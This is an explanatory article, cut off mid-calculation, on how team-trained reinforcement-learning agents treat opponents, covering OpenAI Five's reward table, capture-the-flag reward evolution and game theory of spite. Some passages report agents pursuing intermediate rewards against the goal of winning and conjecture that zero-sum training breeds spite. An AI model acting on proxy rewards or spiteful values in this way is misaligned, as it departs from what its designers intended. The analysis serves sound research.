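# How AI agents trained in teams learn to treat their opponents

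## Team games, shared rewards and the question about opponents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number that its designers attach to the results they want. Since about 2018, researchers have used it to train teams of AI agents to play against other teams. Teammates share their reward and learn to work together. They also learn ways of dealing with their opponents, such as chasing them, blocking their path, tagging them or shutting them out. These are all opponent-directed behaviors, meaning that they work by affecting the opponents. The question is how these agents learned to treat their opponents, and whether any of that behavior goes beyond what the game required.

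Most of the evidence comes from four lines of work from 2018 to 2021. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) studies hide-and-seek between small teams in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) studies capture the flag in the shooter video game Quake III Arena, where pairs of agents raid each other's bases. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, which played the five-a-side battle game Dota 2 and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. The fourth line of work is on simulated football. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) uses two-a-side matches between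 simple bodies, and the later *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) uses humanoid players.

Team-against-team training continues, now often with robots. Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, put four-legged robots on a real pitch, two against one. *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers three-a-side volleyball between drones. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, trained two teams of robot cars to compete for building material. Hawili, Altmann and colleagues (2026), in *MARL-BattleGrounds*, presented a new test environment for five-a-side combat that records up to 11,192 measurements per game. They compared it with sixteen earlier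 environments and found that none produced a full set of team measurements from its logs, although Dota 2 does log who attacked whom. For the older cases, then, the published record of how agents treated opponents is largely what the researchers chose to count or describe.

### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is whatever chooses the actions: a simulated figure, a hero in a video game, a robot. At each step it receives an observation, acts, and receives a reward. In hide-and-seek, each hider received +1 whenever all the hiders were out of sight and −1 whenever a seeker could see any of them. The standard aim, as Samvelyan (2025) sets it out in the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, is to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

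r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The r's are successive rewards, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The sum has no separate term for what happens to other agents, so training strengthens whichever behavior raises the sum, whether that is obstructing an opponent or leaving it alone.

Training produces a policy, a learned rule that turns what an agent observes into actions. OpenAI Five's policy was a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers. It took in the history of a hero's observations and output a probability for each available action, typically 8,000 to 80,000 of them. During training, the reward changes the network's numbers. Once training stops, the network keeps producing similar actions in similar situations, whether or not they are still rewarded. It is therefore risky to infer a motive directly from a trained agent's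 behavior.

A team reward goes equally to every member of a team, whoever earned it. In the 2021 humanoid football study, both players on the scoring side receive the reward for a goal, even if one never touched the ball. Berner and colleagues used an adjustable setting called team spirit to control how much of the reward was shared. At 0, each hero kept the reward for its own actions, and at 1, the five heroes split all rewards equally.

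A zero-sum game is one in which the two sides' rewards always add to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, each team of robot cars tries to assemble a two-storey structure, but the arena holds one block too few for both to finish. Hawili and colleagues give the winning team +1, the losing team −1 and both teams 0 for a draw, so a team's expected reward equals its win rate minus its loss rate. Training rewards can depart slightly from this pattern. In hide-and-seek, an agent that strayed too far outside the play area lost 10 points, but the other side didn't gain them.

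In mixed-motive games, the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of strategic tests for AI models that handle both images and text, formally defines them as games in which the players' rewards are neither identical nor zero-sum. A shared pasture is a standard example. As Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) explain in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each herder gains by grazing more animals, but everyone loses if the grass runs out.

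Su and colleagues call robot football a "mixed cooperative-competitive" task because teammates cooperate while the teams compete, but the match between the teams is not a mixed-motive game. In a mixed-motive game, both sides can gain from restraint, as when two herders share a pasture. Two teams playing for a win cannot both gain this way, so learning to spare its opponents would not have increased an agent's reward.

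### Where the opponents come from

In training, agents mostly play against current or past copies of themselves, or against others trained alongside them, which is called self-play. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80 percent of its training games and older versions in the other 20 percent. Jaderberg and colleagues trained a population of 30 agents at once and drew both teammates and opponents from it, so two agents could be opponents in one match and teammates in the next. An agent in such training is an "outsider" only for the length of a match, so the word means something different here than it does when people speak of hostility between tribes or nations.

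*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a well-known weakness of self-play, in which agents overfit to a single opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones. The usual remedy is to keep training against old opponents. Su and colleagues, for example, trained attackers and defenders in turn. In each practice game, the side that was learning faced an opponent drawn at random from a pool of the other side's frozen past policies.

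Because the opponents learn too, the problem that an agent faces keeps changing. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term autocurriculum for the sequence of new problems, often increasingly hard, that competing learners create for one another. The paper uses the board game Go as an example. A lone player placing black stones to surround as much of the board as possible soon finds that the best plan is to line the edge, and then has nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game has occupied people for millennia.

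Robot football shows the same process on a small scale. As the defenders in the one-against-one version improved, the attackers went from naive shooting to playing rebounds and adapting their shots, while the defenders learned to intercept. Leibo and colleagues point out that in games structured like rock-paper-scissors, this process can instead become a cycle in which old challenges return.

An autocurriculum explains much of the behavior that looks aggressive. Johanson and colleagues describe capture the flag as an arms race in which agents had to acquire "martial" skills such as aiming, chasing and dodging because rival teams were improving at the same time. On that account, agents learn to attack better because defenses improve, and they don't need a lasting attitude toward the defenders to do so.

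### Rewards along the way

If agents are rewarded only for winning, the reward comes at the end of the match, and it is hard to tell which actions helped. OpenAI Five, for example, had roughly 20,000 steps at which to act in a game of Dota 2. Designers therefore often add rewards for intermediate events, a practice known as reward shaping. In SMAX, a simulator of battles in the style of the video game StarCraft, half of an agent's default return comes from winning and half from damage dealt minus damage received, according to *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026). Agents are so rewarded for hurting the enemy even when the damage does not decide the battle.

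In their 2019 football study, Liu and colleagues warned that shaping can distort what agents optimize and lead to degenerate behavior. They let match results adjust the weight of each added reward during training. Potential-based shaping methods provably leave the best policy unchanged. Berner and colleagues modeled the OpenAI Five rewards loosely on these methods, but they state that the guarantees do not apply to what they built. A habit that OpenAI Five acquired toward enemy heroes could therefore come from the shaping as well as from the aim of winning.

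### Three meanings of "beyond"

Whether trained agents went beyond what the game required depends on what "beyond" means. The word has at least three senses here, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

Agents may harm their opponents more than winning requires, because training rewarded them for it along the way. This would be excess harm, meaning harm to agents outside the team that does not raise the team's chance of winning. It is hard to identify by watching a game. In OpenAI Five's first game against the Dota 2 world champions, most of its heroes left an enemy tower just before it fell and chased the human defenders a fair distance away. They may have been protecting the attack, or they may have been pursuing the gold and experience that a kill brings, both of which training rewarded.

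The list of training rewards and a comparison with agents that learned the same game only from wins and losses can help answer this question, which footage alone cannot settle. In a small experiment of this sort by Berner and colleagues, agents without the intermediate rewards learned much more slowly but still came to beat a scripted opponent consistently, and researchers who watched the games saw them coordinate fights late in play. At least some organized fighting therefore seems not to depend on rewards for intermediate events. This comparison is not always possible. In capture the flag, agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing useful.

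The rules also affect how to interpret a kill count. In the combat game of Hawili and colleagues, the only reward is for the final result, but a team scores points by killing opponents and needs 20 points to win. A high kill count there would not be a sign of excess, because teams have to kill to win.

To judge whether agents went beyond what their designers foresaw, we need to know what the researchers expected before training, which few of them write down. Baker and colleagues are an exception. They had believed that the hiders' defense against ramps would be the last new strategy, and they were surprised when two more appeared. Their surprise is evidence about how well people can predict such systems, which matters to anyone who wants to deploy one. It is much weaker evidence about how the agents treat opponents, because a tactic can surprise its designers and still be exactly what the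 reward favors.

The robot cars are another example. Some learned to enter the other team's area and raise a block in its way, and one took a block from the other team's structure to complete its own. The arena had one block too few, so depriving the other team of material was an obvious way to win, whether or not anybody thought of it beforehand. That is true even though people may well call taking the block "stealing", as Zhao and colleagues do, in quotation marks.

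The most demanding sense concerns what agents do where harming the other side no longer benefits them. If they kept obstructing former opponents there, they would have acquired something like a disposition from the game. This sense is closest to parochial altruism in people, which combines self-sacrificing help for one's own group with hostility to outsiders. Observing the original game can't establish such a disposition, because harm and advantage go together in that game. Testing for it requires putting both the agents and a comparison group without the same training in a situation that separates the two.

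*You Only Align Once* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a language model, although it concerns cooperation. The model learned to cooperate in one game and then, with no further training, entered Sugarscape, a simulated world of trade and competition for resources. Two populations of 100 agents received the same instructions to exploit others and differed only in their training. Trades succeeded 91.5 percent of the time among the trained agents and 21.6 percent among the unmodified ones. This is good evidence that conduct learned in one game can carry over to another, at least in a language model. It does not show that hostility carries over, or that the much narrower networks of 2018 to 2021 would behave the same way.

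Those older networks are also harder to transfer to new games. A language model can read the rules of a new game, whereas OpenAI Five's policy takes as input some 16,000 values that describe a Dota 2 match. A practical test would probably have to keep the familiar world and change what is rewarded in it. Baker and colleagues did transfer their hide-and-seek agents to new tasks, but those tasks tested abilities such as navigation, construction and keeping track of hidden objects, not how the agents treat others.

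Even if an agent keeps harming its opponents when this earns it nothing, it may simply be repeating what it learned. Spite is a stronger claim, because a spiteful agent places negative value on another's reward for its own sake and would give up some of its own reward to lower it. To tell spite from habit, an experiment would have to reduce the agents' reward when they harm an opponent, give them time to learn about this penalty, and see whether they still do the harm.

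## Theory: what a zero-sum game already requires toward opponents

Game theorists describe spite and its opposites with numbers. Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine (2017), in *Empathy in Bimatrix Games*, let a player maximize its own reward plus a weighted share of every other player's. A positive weight makes the player partly altruistic toward the other, a negative weight makes it partly spiteful, and a weight of zero makes it selfish. The idea goes back to the 1880s. With two teams, A and B, team A then maximizes

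R_A + wR_B

where R_A and R_B are the teams' rewards and w is the weight that A places on B's reward. At w = 0.5, team A is benevolent and counts half of whatever B gains as a gain of its own. At w = 0, it is indifferent to B. At w = −1, it is spiteful, and a point that B loses is worth as much to A as a point that A wins.

### Why spite cannot be seen in a two-team zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game R_B = −R_A, so team A's objective becomes

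R_A + wR_B = R_A − wR_A = (1 − w)R_A

The benevolent team maximizes half of R_A, the indifferent team R_A itself, and the spiteful team twice R_A, so any policy that is best for one is best for all three. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) starts from the general fact behind this step: multiplying a player's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant, changes neither its best responses nor the game's Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The result therefore still holds if team B has a weight of its own, or if the two rewards add to a constant other than zero. It fails only when w is 1 or more. At 1, team A no longer cares who wins, and above 1 it tries to lose.

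In a zero-sum game, a benevolent team would play as hard as a spiteful one. It can give its opponent a point only by giving up one of its own, and a team with w = 0.5 values its own point twice as much as its opponent's.

Suppose, for example, that team A has taken team B's flag and must bring it home. Team A can run straight home or hunt B's agents first, while team B can block the route or stay at its base. If B blocks the route, a runner cannot get past, but hunting clears the block. If B stays at its base, a runner gets through, but hunting wastes the remaining time. Each cell gives A's reward, then B's.

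| | B blocks the route | B stays at its base |
|---|---|---|
| A runs | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| A hunts | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B blocks with probability q, hunting earns A an average of q and running earns 1 − q, so the indifferent team hunts when q is above one half. The benevolent team halves both numbers and the spiteful team doubles them, so they also hunt when q is above one half. An observer therefore could not tell the three teams apart by their play against any opponent.

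Changing one cell of the payoff table is enough to make the game no longer zero-sum. Suppose that when A hunts and B blocks, A still gains 1 but B now loses 3, perhaps because B's agents also lose equipment that A can't use. The three teams then no longer behave the same way.

| Team A | Value of hunting | Value of running | Hunts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent (w = 0.5) | −0.5q | 0.5(1 − q) | never |
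| Indifferent (w = 0) | q | 1 − q | q is above 1/2 |
| Spiteful (w = −1) | 4q | 2(1 − q) | q is above 1/3 |

Two test opponents are enough to tell the teams apart. Only the benevolent team runs against an opponent that blocks 60 percent of the time, and only the spiteful team hunts against one that blocks 40 percent of the time. Hunting lowers the spiteful team's average payoff from 0.6 to 0.4 and B's from −0.6 to −1.2. This is spite in the strict sense, because the team accepts a lower payoff to make the other side worse off.

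Relentless play in a two-team zero-sum game is not evidence for or against spite. This argument applies only to best policies, however. A learner whose rewards are twice as large may learn at a different speed, and imperfect agents may differ in ways that perfect ones would not.

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton suspect that training in zero-sum games might produce spite. They argue that lowering the other side's reward is a direct proxy for doing well in such a game, so an agent could come to value it for its own sake. A spiteful agent would score just as well as an indifferent one, so the reward favors neither, and which of the two emerges would depend on how the network learns. Macé and colleagues report no experiment to test their conjecture, and they list concrete tests for spite as future work.

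Designers can also turn any two-player game into a zero-sum one by replacing each player's reward with that reward minus the other player's (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026, *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*). This sets the weight w to −1 for both players. Berner and colleagues similarly subtracted the enemy team's rewards from those of OpenAI Five.

### Conditions that make excess harm visible

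There are five ways to separate harm from advantage, as a test for excess harm requires.

- The match is already decided. Harm can then no longer affect the result, so all of it is excess. Some games never reach this state before they end. In the combat game of Hawili and colleagues, a match still open after 300 time steps is a draw, so a team with a large lead cannot hide and wait.
- Harm has a cost. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, let groups of five agents gather apples and gave each agent a beam that took 50 points from its target and 1 point from its user. Agents that received only their own reward fired often at first and then learned to stop. Leaving retaliation aside, an agent with any weight below −0.02 on its target's reward would have gained by firing, so even a small cost can expose fairly mild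 spite.
- The reward is not exactly zero-sum. Caspar Oesterheld gives an example in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Players in a tournament sometimes get the chance to take 100 points from an opponent, secretly and at no cost. If the organizers pay players for their own points, they have no reason to do it. If the organizers pay by rank, players should always do it, and should even give up a few points of their own for the chance.
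- A neutral agent takes the opponent's place. If its reward has no connection with the team's, chasing it or shutting it in earns the team nothing. The neutral agent's appearance matters, however. If it looks exactly like an opponent, a team that attacks it may only have failed to tell the difference.
- There are more than two sides, so that one side's loss need not be the attacker's gain.

Oesterheld's example also shows that the same act can be excess harm under one payment rule and necessary under another. He proposes splitting the players into two groups, so that each player plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own. Players then never compete for rank with anyone they can hurt, so they have no incentive to hurt others to improve their rank.

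### Three teams

With three teams in a zero-sum game, the rewards satisfy R_A + R_B + R_C = 0. If team B loses 4 points, teams A and C together gain 4, but the team that caused the loss doesn't necessarily get any of them. Suppose A loses 1 point by making an attack that takes 4 from B. Team C then gains 5 without doing anything. If A cares only about its own reward, it won't make this attack.

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Anthony and colleagues, 2020) describes Matching, a simple three-player game with this feature. Each player chooses one of two actions, and the players share a prize of 1. If all three choose the same action, each gets a third. Otherwise the player who chose differently gets nothing and the other two get half each. The loser's third is split equally between its rivals, whichever of them caused the loss. Who harms whom then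 depends on alliances, which Hughes and colleagues also studied in learning experiments.

A third team does not make every kind of spite visible, though. If team A puts the same weight w on both rivals, its objective is

R_A + w(R_B + R_C) = (1 − w)R_A

and the weight drops out of the decision just as it does with two teams. If the weights differ, the objective becomes

(1 − w_C)R_A + (w_B − w_C)R_B

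so what shows is the difference between A's attitudes to its two rivals. In the example, a team with a weight of −1 on both rivals values the attack at −1 + 4 − 5 = −2 and holds back. A team with a weight of −1 on B and 0 on C values it at −1 + 4 = 3 and attacks. Macé and colleagues call a wish to harm the members of one particular group group-specific spite. A three-team game could reveal that, but not ill will toward everyone.

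More rivals also make harming any one of them less useful. Oesterheld notes in his article for the Cooperative AI Foundation that when a ranked tournament has only two players, their games are fully zero-sum. With many players, a randomly chosen opponent is unlikely to be a close rival, so a player gains little by hurting it. But if only two players have a realistic chance of first place and can recognize each other, their encounters are again effectively zero-sum.

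### Safe play and exploitation

A zero-sum game also leaves open which opponent a team should prepare for. One approach is to assume the worst. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, covers every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Hughes and colleagues write it as

max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy = V

Here x and y are the players' strategies, which may mix actions at random, and A is the table of the first player's rewards. The theorem means that the first player has a strategy that earns at least V on average whatever the opponent does, and that the opponent has a strategy that limits the first player's average to V. In the original flag game, V is one half. Team A can guarantee that average by running half the time and hunting half the time, without knowing anything about team B.

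The other approach is exploitation, which means fitting one's play to a particular opponent's weaknesses. Against someone who always plays rock, the best reply is to always play paper, even though the safe strategy is to mix all three moves equally. If team B blocks only 40 percent of the time, team A does best by always running, which raises its average from 0.5 to 0.6. But B may notice and start blocking every time, which would leave A with nothing.

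Neither approach tells us much about attitude. A team that repeatedly exploits an opponent's weakness is doing what its reward favors. A team that plays safe may not exploit the same weakness, which can look like mercy. In the flag game, the team that mixes half and half earns exactly 0.5 against every opponent, including one that makes the same mistake in every match.

Safe play can also be described defensively, as making one's own worst result as good as possible (maximin), or aggressively, as keeping the opponent's best result as low as possible (minimax). Hargreaves Heap and Seven explain that the two rules coincide in two-player zero-sum games, so protecting oneself and limiting the opponent lead to the same strategy.

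In the altered flag game, where a hunted blocker loses 3, maximin and minimax give different strategies. Under maximin, team A still hunts half the time and is sure of 0.5. Under minimax, it hunts only a quarter of the time, which holds B to at most −0.75 but guarantees A only 0.25. Minimax is the more hostile rule, but it involves less hunting because the threat to blockers is already severe, and A has to run more often to lower B's payoff from staying at the base too. The number of attacks is therefore a poor measure of hostility against an opponent that adapts.

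A cautious rule learned in zero-sum play could also persist in other games. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct games with room for mutual gain in which two maximin players each earn more than they would at a Nash equilibrium. If trained agents kept playing defensively in such a game, they might simply be earning good payoffs that way.

### When each side is a team

The minimax theorem treats each side as a single player, which is accurate for a team whose members can coordinate perfectly. *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2017) describes a match between two such teams as a game between two "virtual" players. Real teams often cannot coordinate perfectly. In bridge, partners cannot show each other their cards, and in the combat game of Hawili and colleagues, a message reaches teammates one time step late.

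von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the standard solution for a team that faces a single adversary. The teammates share one reward and can agree on a plan beforehand, but each has to make its random choices independently. A team-maxmin equilibrium is the plan that gives the team the best average result it can guarantee under these limits. As *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) notes, its value is unique, and no other equilibrium of the game is better for the team.

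*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) measures how much a team loses when its members cannot synchronize. In one of its games, two teammates and an adversary each pick one of two actions, and the team scores 1 only if all three picks match. Teammates who share a coin flip always match each other, and the adversary matches them half the time, so they average 1/2. If they flip separate coins, they average 1/4. With m actions per player and n players, the loss can reach a factor of m^(n−2). The game also has an equilibrium in which the team scores nothing. Both teammates always choose the first action, the adversary chooses the second, and neither teammate can raise the score by switching alone.

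These are worst cases. In randomly generated games with two teammates and many actions, Basilico and colleagues found that synchronized teams earned only about 15 percent more than unsynchronized ones.

When both sides are teams whose members randomize independently, the minimax theorem fails, and it matters which team commits to its strategy first. Schulman and Vazirani show this with a team version of matching pennies. A team whose members all choose alike beats a team whose members do not, and if both teams are unanimous, the result depends on whether their choices match. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and the team that commits second can average 0.5 with two players a side and almost 0.94 with five. A team can therefore gain a great deal by learning what the other side is about to do and by hiding its own plans, even if it does not dislike its opponents.

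Zero-sum games between teams are also hard to solve. In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium with two players on each team is as hard as finding one in games with arbitrary rewards, for which no efficient method is known. With one player on each side, a computer can find an exact equilibrium efficiently. The result helps explain why some natural learning algorithms fail to converge in two-against-two games. Trained teams may therefore be some way from the best play the theory describes, and some of their behavior toward opponents may be error or leftover habit.

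Spite is no easier to see when all members of a team receive the same reward and the other team receives its negative, because a weight w on the opponents' reward still only multiplies each member's own reward by 1 − w. This changes when teammates do not fully share rewards, as in OpenAI Five's training at low team spirit. The match is then a game among ten players, and an agent's attitude toward its opponents could show wherever it differs from its attitude toward its teammates.

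### Ties among winning policies

A serious objection to explaining everything by the zero-sum reward is that a team that receives +1 for any win gains no more from a massacre than from a narrow win. Many policies may win equally often, and so earn the same reward, while doing very different amounts of damage. How much harm the team does would then depend on the learning method, for example on which tactic the team happened to find first.

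Go programs provide a test, because the margin of victory in Go measures how badly the loser did. According to *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), programs trained only to win choose inferior moves once they are ahead and often win by small margins. In an experiment reported in *SAI* (2019), Leela Zero, a strong program trained only to win, won all 200 of its games against a weak opponent. SAI, which can aim for a high score, won slightly fewer. Two strong amateurs then judged 20 wins by each program without knowing which had played. They found no inferior moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's wins and 11 of Leela Zero's. Leela Zero also won by significantly smaller margins.

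The objection is right that a win-or-lose reward doesn't determine the margin of victory. In Go, however, the winner played slackly and took less from its opponent than it could have. People may expect a winner to take as much as it can because, as *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) observes, human players go by the score as they play.

Designers can also reward agents for winning by more. KataGo, the Go program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), is rewarded for winning and receives a bonus that grows with the margin, then levels off. The levelling off matters because, if the margin were the whole reward, a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a near-certain narrow one, and the program would win less often. Pursuing damage for its own sake can therefore make a team lose matches, and when it does, a reward for winning alone discourages it.

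The Go result may not carry over to combat games. A Go player can give up a few points and still be certain to win, whereas an opponent left alive in a shooter can come back and score. While the result is in doubt, harm that raises the chance of winning even slightly has a higher expected reward than restraint, although a learner may be unable to detect so small a difference. Discounting also breaks some ties between strategies that are equally certain to win. With a discount factor of 0.999, a win that comes 100 steps later is worth about 10 percent less, so a team that could finish the match has a reason not to prolong it to do more damage.

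Comparing policies that earn a team the same reward also cannot reveal spite, if spite means putting a negative weight on the opponents' reward. In a zero-sum game, two policies that give team A the same reward also give team B the same reward, so a spiteful team A has no reason to prefer either. The policies can still differ in harm that the reward does not count, such as extra kills or time spent shut in a room. To find excess harm in a game with a win-or-lose reward, researchers would have to count such events directly, especially between the moment when a win is secure and the end of the match.

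## The training rewards: what agents were paid to do to opponents

Most agents in team games earned rewards during the match as well as for its result. Some of these rewards were for things done to opponents, such as killing or tagging them or destroying their buildings. Where an agent can collect such rewards without improving its team's chance of winning, they are enough to explain harm beyond what winning requires, without assuming the agent is hostile.

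### OpenAI Five's reward table

A Dota 2 match ends when one team destroys the other's "ancient", the main building in its base. On the way, heroes gather gold and experience, which make them stronger, by killing enemy heroes and the small computer-controlled soldiers known as creeps. Berner and colleagues wrote OpenAI Five's reward table at the start of the project, from their own familiarity with the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. These are its main entries:

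| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier that carries items | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | One hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | One hero |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | One hero |
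| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Denying a creep | 0.15 | One hero |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | One hero |

The entry for killing a hero is negative because a kill already brings very high rewards through gold and experience. The designers subtracted 0.6 to correct for this, not to deter killing. If a kill brings 300 gold and 400 points of experience, for example, the killer earns 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 2.0, and the dead hero loses 1.

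Denying means finishing off a creep on one's own side so that the enemy earns less from it. The table directly rewards this act, whose main purpose is to deprive the opponent, but the reward is worth only as much as 25 units of gold.

### How the enemy's income became a loss

In the reward table alone, a hero's reward does not depend on what the enemy earns. Both teams could do well by collecting gold in different parts of the map and letting the match run on, so these raw rewards describe a mixed-motive game. Berner and colleagues removed that possibility by subtracting the average of the five enemies' rewards from each hero's reward. They reasoned that only one team can win, so whatever benefits one team must hurt the other.

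Suppose an enemy hero picks up 200 gold. It receives a reward of 200 × 0.006 = 1.2, which raises the enemy team's average reward by 0.24. Each of the five heroes on the other team therefore loses 0.24, or 1.2 in total, which they would avoid by keeping the enemy from that gold.

Keeping gold from the enemy can help a team win, but once a match is decided, another 200 gold doesn't change either team's chances. Agents were still rewarded for keeping it from the enemy, so the training reward favored some excess harm, regardless of what the agents went on to do.

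With team spirit and the subtraction combined, a hero's reward was

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄ − ρ̄ₑ

where ρ is the hero's own raw reward, ρ̄ is its team's average, ρ̄ₑ is the enemy team's average and τ is team spirit. From this formula one can work out how much a hero gains or loses when any one hero earns an extra point:

| Team spirit | The hero itself earns 1 | A teammate earns 1 | An enemy earns 1 |
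|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

OpenAI Five's team spirit started at 0.3 and ended at 1.0. At 0.3, an enemy's loss added more than three times as much to a hero's reward as an equal gain by a teammate. This fits downes.ca's *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team*, which reports that the bots stole kills from each other when each was rewarded for its own success. Berner and colleagues kept team spirit low at first so that each hero's rewards could be traced to its own actions. In short tests, a value of 0 worked best at the very beginning, but values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it.

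As team spirit rose to 1.0, the weight on a hero's own earnings fell from 0.76 to 0.2, while the weight on each enemy's stayed at −0.2. An enemy's losses therefore went from counting about a quarter as much as the hero's own gains to counting equally. This resembles parochial altruism in form, with more sharing inside the team and relatively more weight on harm outside it. But the designers wrote both features into the reward formula, so they are not evidence of anything the agents developed on their own.

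### How much a kill counts against a win

With team spirit at 1, the kill in the example above gives each hero 0.4 from the killer's reward and 0.2 from the victim's loss, or 0.6 in all. Every reward except the one for winning is multiplied by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes become so powerful late in a match that late events would otherwise dominate the learning. After 45 minutes, roughly the length of a match, the same kill is worth 0.06 to each hero.

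Winning gives each hero a reward of 5, and the subtraction gives each loser −5, a gap of 10. Near the end of a match, the result therefore matters far more than any kill. It matters less at the start because, even at OpenAI Five's longest time horizon, a reward lost almost two thirds of its value for every 14 minutes of delay. With 45 minutes left to play, the gap of 10 counts for only about 0.4, less than the 0.6 for an immediate kill, so agents had a reason to fight early that didn't depend on who would eventually win.

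The intermediate rewards sometimes led the agents away from the goal of winning. At one stage, the five heroes stayed together in one of the three lanes between the bases and fought anyone who came. This brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team gave up the resources in the other lanes. The designers added the penalty for being in the wrong lane to break this habit, although a later test suggested that the penalty may not have been necessary.

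The other episode happened by accident when a team member, while debugging, replaced 128 of the network's learned numbers with zeros. The altered version won about 55 percent of its games against the original. Berner and colleagues believe that training had missed this improvement because the intermediate rewards stayed about the same.

### Capture the flag: rewards that evolved

For capture the flag, Jaderberg and colleagues used an evolutionary process to set the size of the intermediate rewards. To score, an agent must take the flag from the other team's base and bring it home while its own team's flag is safe there. A tagged opponent drops any flag it is carrying and returns to its base after a delay.

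Training ran on two levels. On the inner level, each agent learned by reinforcement to maximize an internal reward, a discounted sum over thirteen kinds of game event:

w(e₀) + γw(e₁) + γ²w(e₂) + …

Here eₜ is the event at step t, w is the agent's own table of weights for these events, and γ is the discount factor. In six of the events, the agent or its teammate picks up, returns or captures a flag, and in three an opponent does. The other four are tagging an opponent who has a flag, tagging one who doesn't, being tagged while carrying a flag, and being tagged without one.

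On the outer level, the researchers selected for winning. They periodically compared agents in the population of 30 by their estimated chances of beating one another. An agent that did badly copied the better agent's network, weights and training settings. Each copied value had a 5 percent chance of changing by 20 percent, up or down. The agent then played at least 1,000 games before it could change again.

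The designers chose the sign of each reward weight. Tagging an opponent had a positive weight, while being tagged and anything the opponents achieved with a flag had negative weights. The sizes of the weights started at random values between 0.1 and 10. Because evolution changed a weight by 20 percent at a time, it could shrink the reward for tagging nearly to zero but could not turn it into a penalty.

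Early in training, the agents' rewards gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty when the opponents captured a flag both doubled. These weights are relative, and only their relative sizes affect which policy is best.

In a literal sense, this was an acquired preference for tagging, because the inner learner now received more reward for every tag, whether or not it helped the team. But tagging may also have been a good proxy for winning. A tag can stop a capture, and the outer level selected agents by their chances of winning, with no separate credit for tags. Once every agent in the population could fetch a flag, stopping the other side may have become the more valuable skill.

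These readings are compatible. The larger weight may have spread because it helped agents win, and the agents that had it would then learn to tag for the tagging reward. This is not spite, because agents are rewarded for tagging and not for the opponent's loss of reward. The penalty for an opposing capture does depend directly on the opponents' success, but captures decide the match, so preventing them helps a team win.

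The doubling could also be partly due to chance. Because an agent copied a better one as a whole, a high weight on tagging could spread just because the agent that had it played well for other reasons. Jaderberg and colleagues list the greediness of this selection and the difficulty of keeping the population diverse among the limits of their method. A direct test would repeat the training with the tagging weight held fixed.

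The nearest comparison replaced all the evolved weights with the game's standard points. In a version of the game without opponents, agents trained with evolved weights captured an average of 23 flags per match, compared with 14 for agents trained on the standard points. The evolved weights as a whole evidently taught something useful, but that version had nobody to tag, so the result doesn't specifically support the tagging weight. The proxy reading still seems more likely, since the outer level selected for winning.

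### A detour to tag an opponent

A reward that is a good proxy for winning can still lead to harm that does nothing for the result. Suppose an agent is carrying the flag and can capture it after 10 steps, for a reward of 1. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Jaderberg and colleagues used, the capture is worth

0.99¹⁰ = 0.904

Alternatively, the agent can turn aside, tag an opponent at step 3 for a bonus of 0.1, and capture the flag at step 14. This is worth

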